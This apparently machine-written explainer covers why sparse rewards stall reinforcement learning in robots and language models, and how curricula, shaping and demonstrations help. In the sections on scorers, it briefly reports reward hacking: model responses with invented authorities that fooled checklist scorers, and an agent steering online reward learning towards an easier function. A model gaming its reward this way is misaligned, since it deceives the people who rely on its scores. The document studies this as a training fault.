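# How a robot can start learning when its reward can be measured only by acting

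## Why a reward that is measured only after acting makes learning hard

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program, called an agent, observes its situation, acts and receives a reward, which is a number that rates the result. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. Engineers use this method when they can recognise a good result but cannot write down the movements that lead to one. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) gives the example of a robot arm that collects samples. The state is the position of the arm, the actions move the arm, and every sample earns a reward. The agent needs only the reward and a view of the new state after each action to learn, without any description of how the arm or samples behave.

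Measuring reward only after acting makes learning hard when almost no action produces a reward. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes a humanoid "baby" robot surrounded by many objects, only some of which it can learn to control. It does not know at the start which ones. Suppose an engineer wants the robot to push a ball forward as fast as possible and rewards it only when the ball moves. The robot begins with more or less random motor commands. Its arm waves about without moving the ball, so it gets no reward. The next attempt is different but also gets none. The robot needs at least one successful push to learn which movements push the ball, but it will hardly ever produce one until it has learned something about pushing.

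On that account, classical reinforcement learning would fail here. The engineer is imaginary and the failure is only a prediction, which would be wrong if the ball were close enough to the hand for a lucky swing to start the learning. But the same reasoning applies to any task whose first success takes many correct movements in a row.

The robot's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses its actions, usually a neural network whose adjustable numbers (its parameters) determine how likely each action is in each situation. *Reward* is the number the robot receives after acting, and training aims to increase it. A reward is *sparse* if it is zero for almost everything an untrained robot does. The *evaluator* is the person, program or model that produces the score. In evolutionary methods, which work with a population of candidate controllers, the score is called *fitness*. These methods drop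 the low scorers, copy the high scorers with small random changes, and test again. Scientific American's *Evolution Gym Sculpts Novel Robot Bodies and Brains* describes a similar loop for robot bodies, in which one algorithm works out how to control each body and passes its score to another, which keeps and mutates the best designs.

Finally, the *designer's objective* is what the people building the robot want it to achieve, which is distinct from the reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the "reward hypothesis", that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Any task with a goal then has an obvious reward function, which is positive when the agent reaches the goal and zero or less otherwise. But this reward is sparse, and the hypothesis doesn't establish that an agent can learn from it. *Reward Design via Online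 Gradient Ascent* starts from the finding that when an agent is limited in what it can achieve, its designer can do better by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. So the best reward for stating a task may differ from the best reward for learning it, and a high score on the learning reward doesn't guarantee success at the task.

### Learning from answers and learning from scores

In supervised learning, the training data contain the right answers. If a program labels a photograph of a dog "cat", the correct label shows both that the output was wrong and how to change it, by making "dog" more probable. The ball robot gets only a reward. If it manages a push and earns 0.3, the reward doesn't show whether a harder push would have earned more, or which of the last few hundred motor commands mattered.

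In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Abram Demski contrasts learning to predict with learning to act. He defines credit assignment as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy. To learn, he argues, an agent needs a gradient, by which he loosely means a direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement. A predictor always has one because it can move towards whatever it has just observed. An agent learning to act doesn't get one automatically, for two reasons. First, the critical action may come at step 12 and the payoff at step 32, with nothing to connect them. Second, the agent sees feedback only for what it did. Even if it could match every reward to the right action, it would not know whether a reward of 0.3 was good, since that depends on what the alternatives would have earned.

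Demski calls this the "gradient gap". The usual approach is *actor-critic* learning, which trains a critic and an actor together. The critic learns to predict the total reward still to come, and because this is prediction, it has gradients. The actor, which is the policy, learns from the critic's predictions. If the predicted total rises after an action, the action was probably good. Demski objects that this only moves the difficulty, because deciding which parts of a complex system deserve credit requires a model of how they produce results, and such a model is a large part of what the system was supposed to learn.

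An older attempt from the essay shows how a scheme for passing credit can reward parts of a program that contribute nothing. In the 1970s John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, began work on classifier systems, programs made of many small rules that paid one another for services. Under an early scheme, the "bucket brigade", a rule that produced a good output received money and passed some of it back to the rules that had activated it. This led to parasites, rules that could accumulate money by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Another group of researchers gave up on local payments and evolved whole sets of rules, judging each set by its overall performance. That removes the payments the parasites exploited, but a score for the whole set no longer shows which rule earned it.

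### The policy-gradient estimate

There is also a way to learn from scores with no critic at all. The simplest version is an algorithm called REINFORCE. The robot makes one complete attempt, adds up the reward, and computes

$$\hat g = R \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the policy, $T$ for the number of steps in the attempt and $R$ for the total reward. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action $a_t$ that the robot took in state $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm is the direction in which to change the parameters to make that action more likely. Multiplying by $R$ scales this change, so a large positive reward moves the policy a long way towards repeating the action, a small one moves it a little, and a negative one moves it away. Every action in the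 attempt gets the same multiplier, whether it helped or not.

The robot can follow the gradient of its expected reward without knowing how the world responds to its actions, such as how a ball rolls. Let $\tau$ be a whole attempt and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. Because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is the average of $R(\tau)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$ over the robot's own attempts. The probability $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the probabilities with which the policy picks its actions and the probabilities with which the world responds. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms have zero gradient because they do not contain $\theta$, so only the policy's terms remain.

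A robot with a single decision makes the behaviour of the estimate easy to see. Let it push with probability $p$ and wait with probability $1-p$, where one parameter sets $p$ through the standard logistic curve. The gradient of the log-probability is then $1-p$ for pushing and $-p$ for waiting, and the average update comes to

$$p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{push}} - R_{\text{wait}}).$$

The average update depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If both actions earn 7, individual updates move the policy back and forth but cancel out on average. If both earn 0, every update is zero. If pushing earns 1 and waiting earns 0, but the probability $p$ of pushing is tiny, the slope is roughly $p$, but every update is zero until the robot happens to push.

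Published versions of the formula vary. *Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a program to trace paths through a graph of causes and effects. Its version of the formula has a minus sign in front, averages over a batch of attempts, uses a separate reward for each step and adds an entropy term, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are. The minus sign is most likely there because machine-learning software conventionally minimises a loss instead of maximising a reward.

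### Does trial and error need a model of the world?

A commenter on Demski's essay first understood Demski to be claiming that learning to act always requires two levels, one that predicts and one that acts. The commenter offered evolution and REINFORCE as counterexamples.

Demski and the commenter partly agreed about evolution. Demski grants in the essay that natural evolution learns "directly", because the reproductive success of each genome provides all the gradient it needs. He denies that engineers can replicate this, since in artificial evolution somebody has to decide which candidates survive. The commenter replied that reinforcement learning research usually assumes a good reward function anyway, which settles how to choose the survivors, and that evolution works without identifying which of an animal's actions deserved credit. Demski answered that evolution gets far more information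 than a single agent does, because each generation yields a comparison across many genomes. To get the equivalent, one robot would have to try several actions at the same moment and see a score for each, which it could do only with a model.

How useful this answer is depends on whether the robot can start over. On a laboratory bench, where someone puts the ball back after every attempt, a hundred controllers can face nearly the same situation, so they can be compared. They can also be compared in a simulator, though Demski regards learning in one as "100% cheating" because the simulator is itself a good model of the environment. A robot that runs continuously with no resets can't make this comparison, so Demski's point stands there.

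Demski changed his mind about REINFORCE. He first objected that the algorithm relies on episodes, stretches of time whose rewards don't depend on what happens before or after. If the episode never ends, the algorithm never updates. The commenter suggested crediting all earlier actions at every reward, giving less weight to those further back. Demski at first took this for a crude built-in model that assumes recent actions matter most. He then reasoned that an action blamed for an unavoidable punishment on one occasion should get undeserved credit on another, so the mistakes ought to average out, and the shrinking weight can express how much the agent cares about distant rewards. He ended by calling REINFORCE a plausible counterexample, and he later added a passage on policy gradients to the essay. In its example, a company earns 100,000 in a quarter, can't tell whether that is good or bad,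 and gives its chief executive a fraction of it regardless. Many such payments will be undeserved, but on average the incentive is in the right direction.

He cautions that the errors cancel only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations, a property he calls ergodicity, and in the real world that could take longer than anyone can wait. He also says he is unsure which assumptions the mathematics requires.

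The commenter seems to be right, since REINFORCE learns from scores without predicting anything. Its learning is noisy, and a critic reduces that noise. But the disagreement doesn't matter for the ball robot, because $R = 0$ on every attempt. REINFORCE multiplies its gradient by zero, and a critic that has seen only zeros will learn to predict zero everywhere.

### Untried actions, unknown objectives and tied scores

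So "the robot can't know its reward until it acts" covers several difficulties, and they call for different repairs.

One difficulty is that the robot doesn't know the reward for an action it hasn't tried. If it has pushed only with its left hand, it doesn't know what reward it would get for pushing with its right. Every reinforcement learner faces this problem, even when rewards are plentiful. The remedy is to try different actions, which takes time and breaks some equipment. Policy-gradient methods work quite well despite this problem.

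The problem is different when the objective itself is not yet known. Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, point out that a user often has only an implicit understanding of the task, and propose learning the reward function from interaction with that user. However many more attempts such a robot makes, it learns nothing about what the user wants unless somebody judges them. An agent that learns its reward function while already optimising for it may also steer the learning towards a function that is easier to satisfy, a hazard that Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* covers a related case, in which the agent never perceives its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by an experiment, which may take time or resources. A robot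 that had to stop work to weigh what it had collected would be an example.

The ball robot's problem differs from both of these because the engineer knows what counts as success and scores every attempt correctly, but every attempt gets the same score. An evolutionary method then has no reason to keep one controller over another, so it selects at random. Further attempts help only if one of them breaks the tie, and in a corridor where the robot is rewarded only at the far end, that becomes less likely as the corridor gets longer. Researchers in evolutionary robotics call this failure to start the *bootstrap problem*. Ties can also occur among agents that are already good, if the test no longer shows which is best. University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes a system built on the idea that the evaluation should get harder as the agent improves.

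The name is unfortunate, because "bootstrapping" already has another meaning in the field. In *Learning to Play* (2026) it is the practice of working out the value of a state from earlier estimates of value. A common form of the update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,],$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated future reward from state $s$, $s'$ is the state that came next, $r$ is the reward received on the way, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ is a discount, normally just below one, on later rewards. Once the ball has moved, this is very useful. The state just before the push gains value, then the state before that, and the robot gradually learns which positions lead towards a push. Before the ball has moved, every term in the bracket is zero (assuming the estimates start there) and nothing changes. Bootstrapping in this sense does not solve the bootstrap problem.

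*Causal Question Answering with Reinforcement Learning* uses "bootstrapping" in yet another sense, to mean training the agent on expert demonstrations before it learns from its own attempts. The demonstrations come from a breadth-first search, which checks all the short paths through the graph before the longer ones. The stated reasons for using them are sparse rewards and a large number of possible actions. This kind of bootstrapping addresses the bootstrap problem, since it gives the agent successes it might never have found alone.

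## Finding out why a learner gets no signal

An engineer usually notices the problem when the reward curve doesn't rise, but the curve alone doesn't show the cause. At least four faults can stop a learner from improving, and fixing one may not help with another. Every attempt may fail, or every attempt may get the same score, even a high one. The scores may differ, but the learner may credit the wrong actions. Or, in what researchers call *deception*, the scores may improve while leading the learner towards a dead end.

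| Fault | What the training records show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt succeeds | Reward at zero from the start, with no differences between attempts | Check that attempts finish and that the scorer can read them; then easier tasks, rewards for partial progress or demonstrations |
| Every attempt scores the same | Average reward may be high, but attempts at the same task show no spread | Harder tasks if the attempts really are equally good; a finer scorer if they are not |
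| Credit goes to the wrong actions | Scores differ and the policy changes, but success rises slowly or erratically | A critic or another estimate of what each step contributed |
| Scores lead to a dead end | Reward rises and levels off, while success at the full task stays flat or falls | A different reward, or exploration that doesn't depend on the reward |

### A corridor that pays only at the far end

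An invented example shows how badly the all-failures case scales. A robot walks down a corridor and has to choose left or right at 20 points. A wrong choice ends the trial, and only the far end pays, with a reward of 1. A robot that chooses at random makes all 20 choices correctly with probability $2^{-20}$, or once in 1,048,576 trials on average. The probability that 10,000 trials all fail is

$$(1 - 2^{-20})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99.$$

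A failed trial produces a policy-gradient update of zero, so after 10,000 trials the robot almost certainly still has its initial policy. It would need about 727,000 trials for an even chance of at least one success.

With 10 choices instead of 20, the same 10,000 trials would produce about ten successes. Learning also gets much easier once it has begun. If a few updates raise the probability of each correct choice from 0.5 to 0.6, a robot facing 20 choices reaches the end about once in 27,000 trials. At 0.9, it reaches the end about once in eight.

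Some failed trials are also better than others. A robot that goes wrong at the 19th choice has done far better than one that goes wrong at the first, but both earn zero, so the score leaves out information about progress that the trials contain.

### The bootstrap problem in evolutionary robotics

Researchers in evolutionary robotics ran into this fault when they tried to evolve controllers for whole tasks instead of simple reflexes. In *Evolution of Complex Autonomous Robot Behaviors using Competitive Fitness*, Nelson, Grant and colleagues (2003) evolved neural networks to play Capture the Flag. Two teams of robots play in a maze, and the first robot to get near the other team's goal object wins. Nelson and colleagues wanted to select controllers mainly on whether they won, so that human ideas about how to play would not restrict what evolution could find. But the first controllers were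 random networks that could not complete the game. Competition doesn't help at that point, because a game between two teams that can't find a goal ends in a draw.

Matteini (2018), in *An overview on automatic design of robot controllers for complex tasks*, describes the bootstrap problem as a flat region in a landscape where each point is a possible controller and its height is that controller's fitness. A search that moves to better neighbours cannot progress if all the neighbours are equally high. Following Mouret and Doncieux (2009), who proposed behavioural diversity as a remedy, Matteini treats this as the main cause of failure on complex tasks. He also notes that fitness functions that measure only success or failure need the least prior knowledge and restrict the solutions least, but the bootstrap problem affects them heavily.

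Nelson and colleagues dealt with the trade-off by using two scores. Each controller played two games against a randomly chosen opponent from the same population. Two wins earned 3 points, a win and a draw earned 1, and a win and a loss earned 0.5. A controller with no wins instead got a score of zero or below, which depended on how far its team's best robot had travelled, with penalties for getting stuck and for sending the motors commands outside their range. Distance stopped counting at half the length of the maze. Because the fitter half of the population replaced the other half in each generation, distance stopped affecting selection once half the controllers had won a game.

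This worked, though slowly where the task was hard. In a run held entirely in a very difficult maze, no controller won both its games until after generation 100. The best score in each generation then moved back and forth between the values for one win and two, while the population's total number of wins kept rising over the next 200 generations. The best score looked stalled because it was already near its maximum and didn't show that more controllers could now finish a game.

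### Language models and groups of equal scores

The same fault occurs in language models that learn from scores. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to one question, and the training program compares their rewards. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) gives the *advantage* of answer $j$ as

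$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_j$ is the reward for that answer, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the group and $\sigma$ is the group's standard deviation, a measure of its spread. The advantage takes the place of the total reward in the policy-gradient estimate. Answers above the group's mean become more likely and answers below it become less likely. If all the answers earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the group teaches nothing. (The spread is then zero too, so programs usually add a small constant to the denominator.)

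Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. If the answers are independent, all $G$ answers in a group get the same score with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With 8 answers per group and a success rate of 0.001, every answer is wrong in about 99.2% of groups. At a success rate of 0.999, every answer is correct in about 99.2% of groups, and the model learns just as little from them. At 0.5, fewer than 1% of groups have identical scores.

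*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that, with right-or-wrong rewards, a group produces a non-zero advantage only if it contains both correct and incorrect answers. It treats all-incorrect groups as the more serious case, because the model has not yet produced a success to learn from. An all-correct group may just mean that the model has learned what it can from the question.

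*Shop-R1* (2025), which trains language models to simulate online shoppers, shows that punishing failure with a score of −1 instead of 0 makes no difference under GRPO. Each answer's distance from the mean doubles, but so does the standard deviation that GRPO divides it by, so the advantages stay the same. If every answer fails, the mean is −1 and every advantage is still zero.

Another way to supply the missing variety is to add artificial zero-reward samples to a group of correct answers. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates the effect. With eight correct answers and one artificial failure, each correct answer gets an advantage of 1/3. With eight artificial failures, each gets about 0.97. The advantage keeps growing as more failures are added, but the paper warns that a larger advantage doesn't lead to better performance. The added failures allow the model to update again, but all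 eight correct answers get the same advantage, so the model still doesn't learn whether one of them was better than another.

In real training runs, groups lose signal both when most answers succeed and when all of them fail. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that as GRPO raises a model's accuracy, most answers get advantages near zero, while a shrinking share of failures get large negative ones. In a group of eight with one failure, the failed answer gets an advantage of roughly −2.6 and each correct answer only about 0.4. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems on which every answer failed, at many points during training and for two versions of GRPO, and found that a higher share predicted lower performance. This correlation is limited evidence that the missing updates held the model back, since a worse model leaves more problems unsolved whatever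 the cause.

### Telling a dead run from a slow one

Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training language models on one or a few graphics processors, describes two runs that looked alike. In one, the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was so far beyond the model that every answer in every group failed, and the model could not have learned anything however long the run continued. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model was training on hard competition mathematics, and 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had already written the order to stop the run when it turned out that the model was learning steadily from the steps that contained groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

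The number to watch is the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and Verma recommends counting all-wrong and all-right groups separately. The average reward can't replace this number, because an average of 0.5 can occur when half the answers in each group are correct, which gives the learner plenty to learn from, or when half the groups are all correct and half are all wrong, which gives it nothing. The loss isn't reliable either, because its other terms can keep it changing after the part that depends on reward has gone to zero.

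A reward of zero on every attempt doesn't prove that the task is too hard. Verma also trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target. In the first version, a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes) cut off every answer. The model might have been able to solve the puzzle, but it never produced a complete answer to score. In the third version, the limit was 1,024 tokens, only about 3% of answers ran over, and the reward reached 2.96 out of about 3. Easier puzzles or better exploration would not have fixed the original problem, so it's worth reading a few failed attempts before trying either.

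These are one person's accounts of individual runs, so they don't establish how common each fault is. They do show that a reward of zero can occur in at least three situations, only one of which calls for an easier task.

### Scorers that stop separating answers

Equal scores are harder to interpret when there is no answer key. For tasks such as creative writing, engineers often use a second language model to score each response against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. If all the responses to a request get 0.9, they may be equally good, or the second model may be unable to distinguish them.

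Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, scored a model's responses in several ways, before training and after 120 steps of training with a fixed rubric for each request. Under checklist scoring, which counts how many requirements a response meets, the average score rose from 0.878 to 0.945. The share of groups with identical scores, from which the model could have learned nothing, rose from 18.8% to 53.1%.

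Under continuous scoring, in which the evaluator gives each criterion a number between 0 and 1, the share of groups with identical scores fell from 50.0% to 34.4%. This complicates the claim that fixed scorers become less able to distinguish between attempts as the model improves. Li and colleagues list saturation as the typical risk of continuous scoring and sparsity as that of checklists, but in this comparison the checklist saturated. An engineer therefore has to measure the spread of scores for the particular model and task rather than assume which scorer will fail.

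An engineer also can't tell from a narrow spread of scores alone what caused it. Li and colleagues distinguish criteria that are too general to capture the differences between responses from a scorer that gives different responses similar scores. More specific criteria can fix the first problem. On the same 128 writing responses, with the same continuous scoring, replacing general criteria with criteria specific to each request raised the typical spread within a request from 0.026 to 0.037 and barely changed the average score. If the problem is the scorer, the engineer needs to change how it scores, for instance by comparing responses in pairs or deducting points for particular flaws.

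Their system, EvoRS, is designed to automate this diagnosis. Every five training steps, another language model examines recent responses and their scores, looks for a fault, and proposes changes to the criteria, the scoring method or the way the scores combine. The system tests each proposal on the same saved responses and keeps the current rules unless a proposal is better. On a roleplay benchmark, the untrained model scored 60.9, a model trained with fixed rubrics for each request scored 60.0, and the EvoRS model scored 65.7.

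Li and colleagues also trained a new model using EvoRS's final rules from the start, and it scored only 60.6. So the gain doesn't seem to come from EvoRS finding a set of rules that would have worked better all along. Rules that separate the responses of a trained model may be of little use early in training. The evidence is weaker for writing, where EvoRS scored 57.0 and the fixed final rules 56.3, and language models did the judging in both domains.

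### When the scores differ but the credit is wrong

A learner can learn slowly even when its scores vary a lot. Suppose a wrong choice in the corridor no longer ends the trial, and the reward is the number of correct choices out of 20. A robot that chooses at random earns 10 on average. If it makes 12 correct choices, its reward is 2 above average, and a method that applies one multiplier to the whole trial will strengthen all 20 choices, including the 8 wrong ones. These errors average out over many trials, but the robot needs many more trials than it would if it knew which choices were correct.

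This fault is easy to confuse with a complete absence of success, since both produce a flat curve early on. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when an engineer uses the repair for one on the other. They gave a small language model a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph and asked it for the path from the centre to a particular tip. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never found the right path. Neither a plain variant of GRPO nor any of three methods that should do better when rewards are scarce produced a single success.

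One of the three, VinePPO, improves credit assignment, which can't help when every attempt fails. It has the model complete a partly finished answer several times from just before a reasoning step and several times from just after, and credits the step with the change in the success rate. On the hard graph every completion failed, so the success rate was zero before and after every step, and every step got zero credit.

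Another method has a separate model, called a prover, finish the partial answers. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve 65% and 85% of the hard graphs, and these gave non-zero credit to about half or more of the steps. The learner still never solved the task, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers were too different from the learner, so that credit went to steps that helped the prover but that the learner could not build on.

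The picture was quite different on a small graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model succeeded about 20% of the time before training. All four methods learned the task, and VinePPO needed fewer rounds of training than the plain method. That is what one would expect if credit assignment was now the bottleneck. (The extra completions made each round roughly five times slower, so fewer rounds need not mean less computing time.)

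Changing the data while keeping the same algorithm did work on the hard graph. When half of the training examples were graphs with five branches of five nodes, the plain method learned to solve the hard ones as well. The experiments used one small model and one family of puzzles, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods because no official code was available. The experiments don't show whether the result holds for mathematics or programming. But the explanation for VinePPO's failure follows from its formula and applies to any task on which every completion fails.

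### Scores that improve towards a dead end

Deception is harder to spot because learning appears to go well at first. For example, the original corridor could also have a side passage at the entrance that gives a reward of 1 for each of five steps and then stops, while the far end of the corridor gives 20. The robot soon finds the side passage, and its score climbs to 5 and stays there. To do better, it would have to give up a guaranteed 5 and get no reward for a very long time, but every update pushes it back toward the side passage.

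Matteini describes a basic search procedure that fails in this way. It tries a random neighbour of the current controller, moves there if the neighbour scores better, and stops when no neighbour does. It therefore ends at a local peak, which may not be near the highest one. Some variants, such as simulated annealing, occasionally accept a worse controller to escape a local peak. This can get a search past a small dip in score, but is unlikely to get it past 20 unrewarded choices.

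Prakash and Buvanesh produced a case of this while looking for easy examples to train on. When they mixed the hard graphs with graphs that had only two branches of five nodes, the training reward rose to about 0.5 and stopped. The model had learned to check two branches and then answer, which solved every easy graph but none of the hard ones. When the easy graphs instead had five branches of two nodes, the model learned to look up the answer directly in the list of connections, and the reward again stopped near 0.5. In both mixtures the model received a real signal, but the signal reinforced a method that was useless for the hard graphs. With a mixture of all the sizes, including the graphs with five branches of five nodes, the reward reached 1.0.

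The scoring itself can also be the problem, and a higher score may then not reflect even partial success. Li and colleagues scored 20 writing responses that showed signs of reward hacking, such as invented authorities. The responses averaged 0.958 under checklist scoring, 0.709 under continuous scoring, and 0.423 under scoring that deducted points for flaws. Training a model on the checklist scores would have done little to stop it from inventing authorities.

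More spread in the scores doesn't protect against this. In the roleplay experiments, a method that kept adding criteria to its rubric had the largest variance in rewards for the same request, 0.0137 against 0.0063 for EvoRS. Yet the model it trained scored 59.6 on the benchmark, below the untrained model, and had the highest rate of reward hacking of all the methods tested. The differences in reward apparently didn't reflect the quality of the responses.

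Only a separate test of the designer's objective will reveal this fault. The records that reveal equal scores will miss it, because the scores within groups are mixed, the updates are non-zero and the reward is rising. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

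## Giving the learner a first signal: easier stages, extra rewards and demonstrations

When a robot fails every trial, its designer can make the task easier for a while, reward partial progress, or show the robot how to succeed. Each of these requires knowledge that a simple reward for success doesn't. To make the task easier, the designer has to know which versions the robot can already manage and which of those will prepare it for the real one. To reward progress, the designer has to have an idea of what progress looks like, possibly before anyone has solved the task. A demonstration requires a person or program that can already do the task.

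### Starting next to the goal

In the corridor with 20 left-or-right choices, a robot that chooses at random reaches the reward about once in a million trials. If the designer can start the robot anywhere, it can begin just before the last choice. There it has an even chance of success, so it needs two trials on average to earn its first reward. The designer then moves the start back by one choice. If the robot has kept what it learned, it again faces one unknown choice and needs two more trials on average. Learning all 20 choices this way takes about 40 trials.

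That figure depends heavily on the robot keeping what it learned. Suppose that one success raises the probability of repeating a correct choice only to $q$. A robot that starts $k$ choices from the end has to get one new choice and $k-1$ old ones right, so the expected total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{20} \frac{2}{q^{\,k-1}}.$$

This comes to about 130 trials with $q = 0.9$ and about 82,000 with $q = 0.6$, with more than three-quarters of the 82,000 in the last three stages. The sum ignores further practice on the old choices, which would help. So the designer should wait until the robot succeeds reliably before moving the start back.

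The reward stays the same throughout, because the robot earns it only at the far end. But the designer has to know which positions lie on the correct route and be able to start the robot there. Starting it there is easy in a simulator or a real corridor, but much harder if the robot has to start halfway through a jump.

### Incremental evolution

Researchers who evolve controllers often change the task rather than the starting point. In *incremental evolution*, they first evolve a population on an easy version of the task, then make the task harder and continue with the same population. They hope that the controllers that solve one version are close enough to those that solve the next for random changes to produce them.

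In *Robust Non-linear Control through Neuroevolution*, Gomez (2003) tested this on a simulated cart carrying two poles. A neural network has to keep both poles upright by moving the cart, without information about how fast the poles are moving. The task gets harder as the poles become closer in length, so Gomez kept the long pole's length fixed and varied the short pole's length to set the difficulty.

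Gomez evolved controllers directly at eight lengths of the short pole, with 50 runs at each. At 0.4 metres, 20% of the runs succeeded. Only one succeeded at 0.45 metres, and none did at 0.5 metres. Another 50 runs began with a pole of 0.1 metres and lengthened it by 0.02 metres after each success. If a population got stuck, the program halved the increment. These staged runs always solved the task at 0.44 metres, and they solved it at 0.5 metres with a probability of 0.96. They also needed 75% fewer evaluations than direct evolution to reach 0.4 metres.

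This is strong evidence for staging, but it comes from a task with one adjustable quantity whose effect on difficulty Gomez already knew. Fukunaga found in *Application of an Incremental Evolution Technique to Spacecraft Design Optimization* that a badly chosen first stage can do harm. The task was to choose the length and diameter of a probe that would bury itself in Martian soil on impact, and a design's score was its depth of penetration divided by its length. Fukunaga evolved designs for 30 generations in soil of one hardness, then for 70 in the target soil, and averaged 30 runs for each choice of first soil. Starting in soft soil gave better designs than using the target soil throughout, but starting in very hard soil gave significantly worse ones.

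Fukunaga suggests that the best solutions to a useful first stage should lie roughly where those of the real task lie, and should be easier for the search method to find. The two-branch graphs in the previous section were easy, but their best solutions lay too far from those of the real task. A person's sense of which task is easier doesn't reliably predict whether a stage meets either condition. Fukunaga could check by plotting the score of every design because there were only two numbers to choose, but nobody can do that for a neural network with thousands of weights.

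Staging sometimes makes little difference to the final result. In *Competitive Relative Performance and Fitness Selection for Evolutionary Robotics*, Nelson took one set of random controllers for the Capture the Flag game and evolved it under four conditions. Two of the resulting populations played only in the hardest maze, while the other two worked through seven mazes of increasing difficulty. The staged populations began winning sooner, but by generation 450 each of the four won about 20 of the 80 games in a tournament in the hardest maze. In a later test, one of the staged populations did slightly better than the rest. Each run took three to four weeks of computing, so Nelson used only one set of initial controllers, and luck could have affected the comparison.

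### The rescue experiment

A designer can also divide a task into parts instead of offering easier versions of the whole. Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen did this in *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers* with the e-puck, a round robot 75 millimetres across. The robot had to leave a room containing obstacles, find a teammate in a maze and guide the teammate back to the room. The maze was a double T-maze, which forks twice and so has four possible ends. Lights flashing on the left or right of the first corridor showed which way to turn at each fork.

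Duarte and colleagues evolved one network for the whole task if they could find a fitness function that got evolution started and produced a reliable controller. If they couldn't, they split the task and tried again. One network was enough for leaving the room. Its fitness function gave at least 5 for getting out and partial credit between 0 and 1 for failing, depending on how close the robot had come to the exit.

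The maze was harder, and a single network solved it only 40% of the time on average over ten runs. So the researchers evolved separate networks for following a wall, turning left and turning right, and then a fourth network, called an arbitrator, to select which of them controlled the robot. They reused these three networks for the return journey with a new arbitrator, and a final arbitrator selected between leaving the room, solving the maze and returning.

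| Part of the task | Runs | Average solve rate | Best controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room | 10 | 52% | 96% |
| Solve the maze with a single network | 10 | 40% | 83% |
| Follow a wall | 5 | 99% | 100% |
| Turn left | 5 | 89% | 100% |
| Turn right | 5 | 69% | 100% |
| Solve the maze with an arbitrator | 10 | 93% | 99.5% |
| Return to the room with an arbitrator | 10 | 75% | 100% |
| Whole rescue | 10 | 85% | 93% |

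The averages don't show how many runs failed. Only three of the ten runs for leaving the room produced a controller that succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the robots in the other seven mostly spun or circled, often hitting walls. Dividing the task let the researchers discard those runs and build on the best network from each stage. If one network had to learn the whole task in a single run, failing at any part could ruin the result.

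On the real robot, the best complete controller succeeded in 22 of 24 trials (92%), and both failures came on the way back. These trials had no teammate. When the robot reached the correct end of the maze, the researchers remotely triggered the sensor that would have detected the teammate, so the 92% measures only whether the robot can find its way there and back. The researchers also ran some demonstrations with a real teammate programmed to follow, but reported no success rate for them.

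Duarte and colleagues don't report trying to evolve the entire rescue at once, so the experiment doesn't show how well that would have worked. They compared the two approaches directly on the maze, where dividing the task raised the average solve rate from 40% to 93%, with the help of extra runs for the parts.

The method also requires a task whose parts can be learned separately. Duarte and colleagues cite an experiment by Christensen and Dorigo in which connected robots had to move towards a light while avoiding holes. Neither training on sub-tasks in sequence nor making the environment gradually harder helped, because the two skills were too interdependent.

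### An extra reward that stops after the first win

Nelson's fitness function for Capture the Flag , described in the previous section, took the other approach and rewarded partial progress. In symbols, the fitness of a controller $p$ is

$$F(p) = \begin{cases} F_{\text{win}}(p) & \text{if } p \text{ wins at least one game} \\ F_{\text{travel}}(p) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $F_{\text{win}}$, the points for wins, is always positive and $F_{\text{travel}}$, which depends mainly on distance, never is. Any winner therefore outranks any controller without a win, however well the latter travels. The designer needs to know only that a robot has to be able to cross half the maze before it can win, and doesn't have to know how to play.

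In one of the populations that played only in the hardest maze, no controller won any of the 2,000 games in the first 25 generations, so selection depended entirely on the travel score. Wins slowly became more common, and after generation 300 they determined almost all of the selection. Nelson considers it very unlikely that wins alone could have got this population started. That seems right, since there were no wins to select on at first, but Nelson didn't check by running a population without the travel score.

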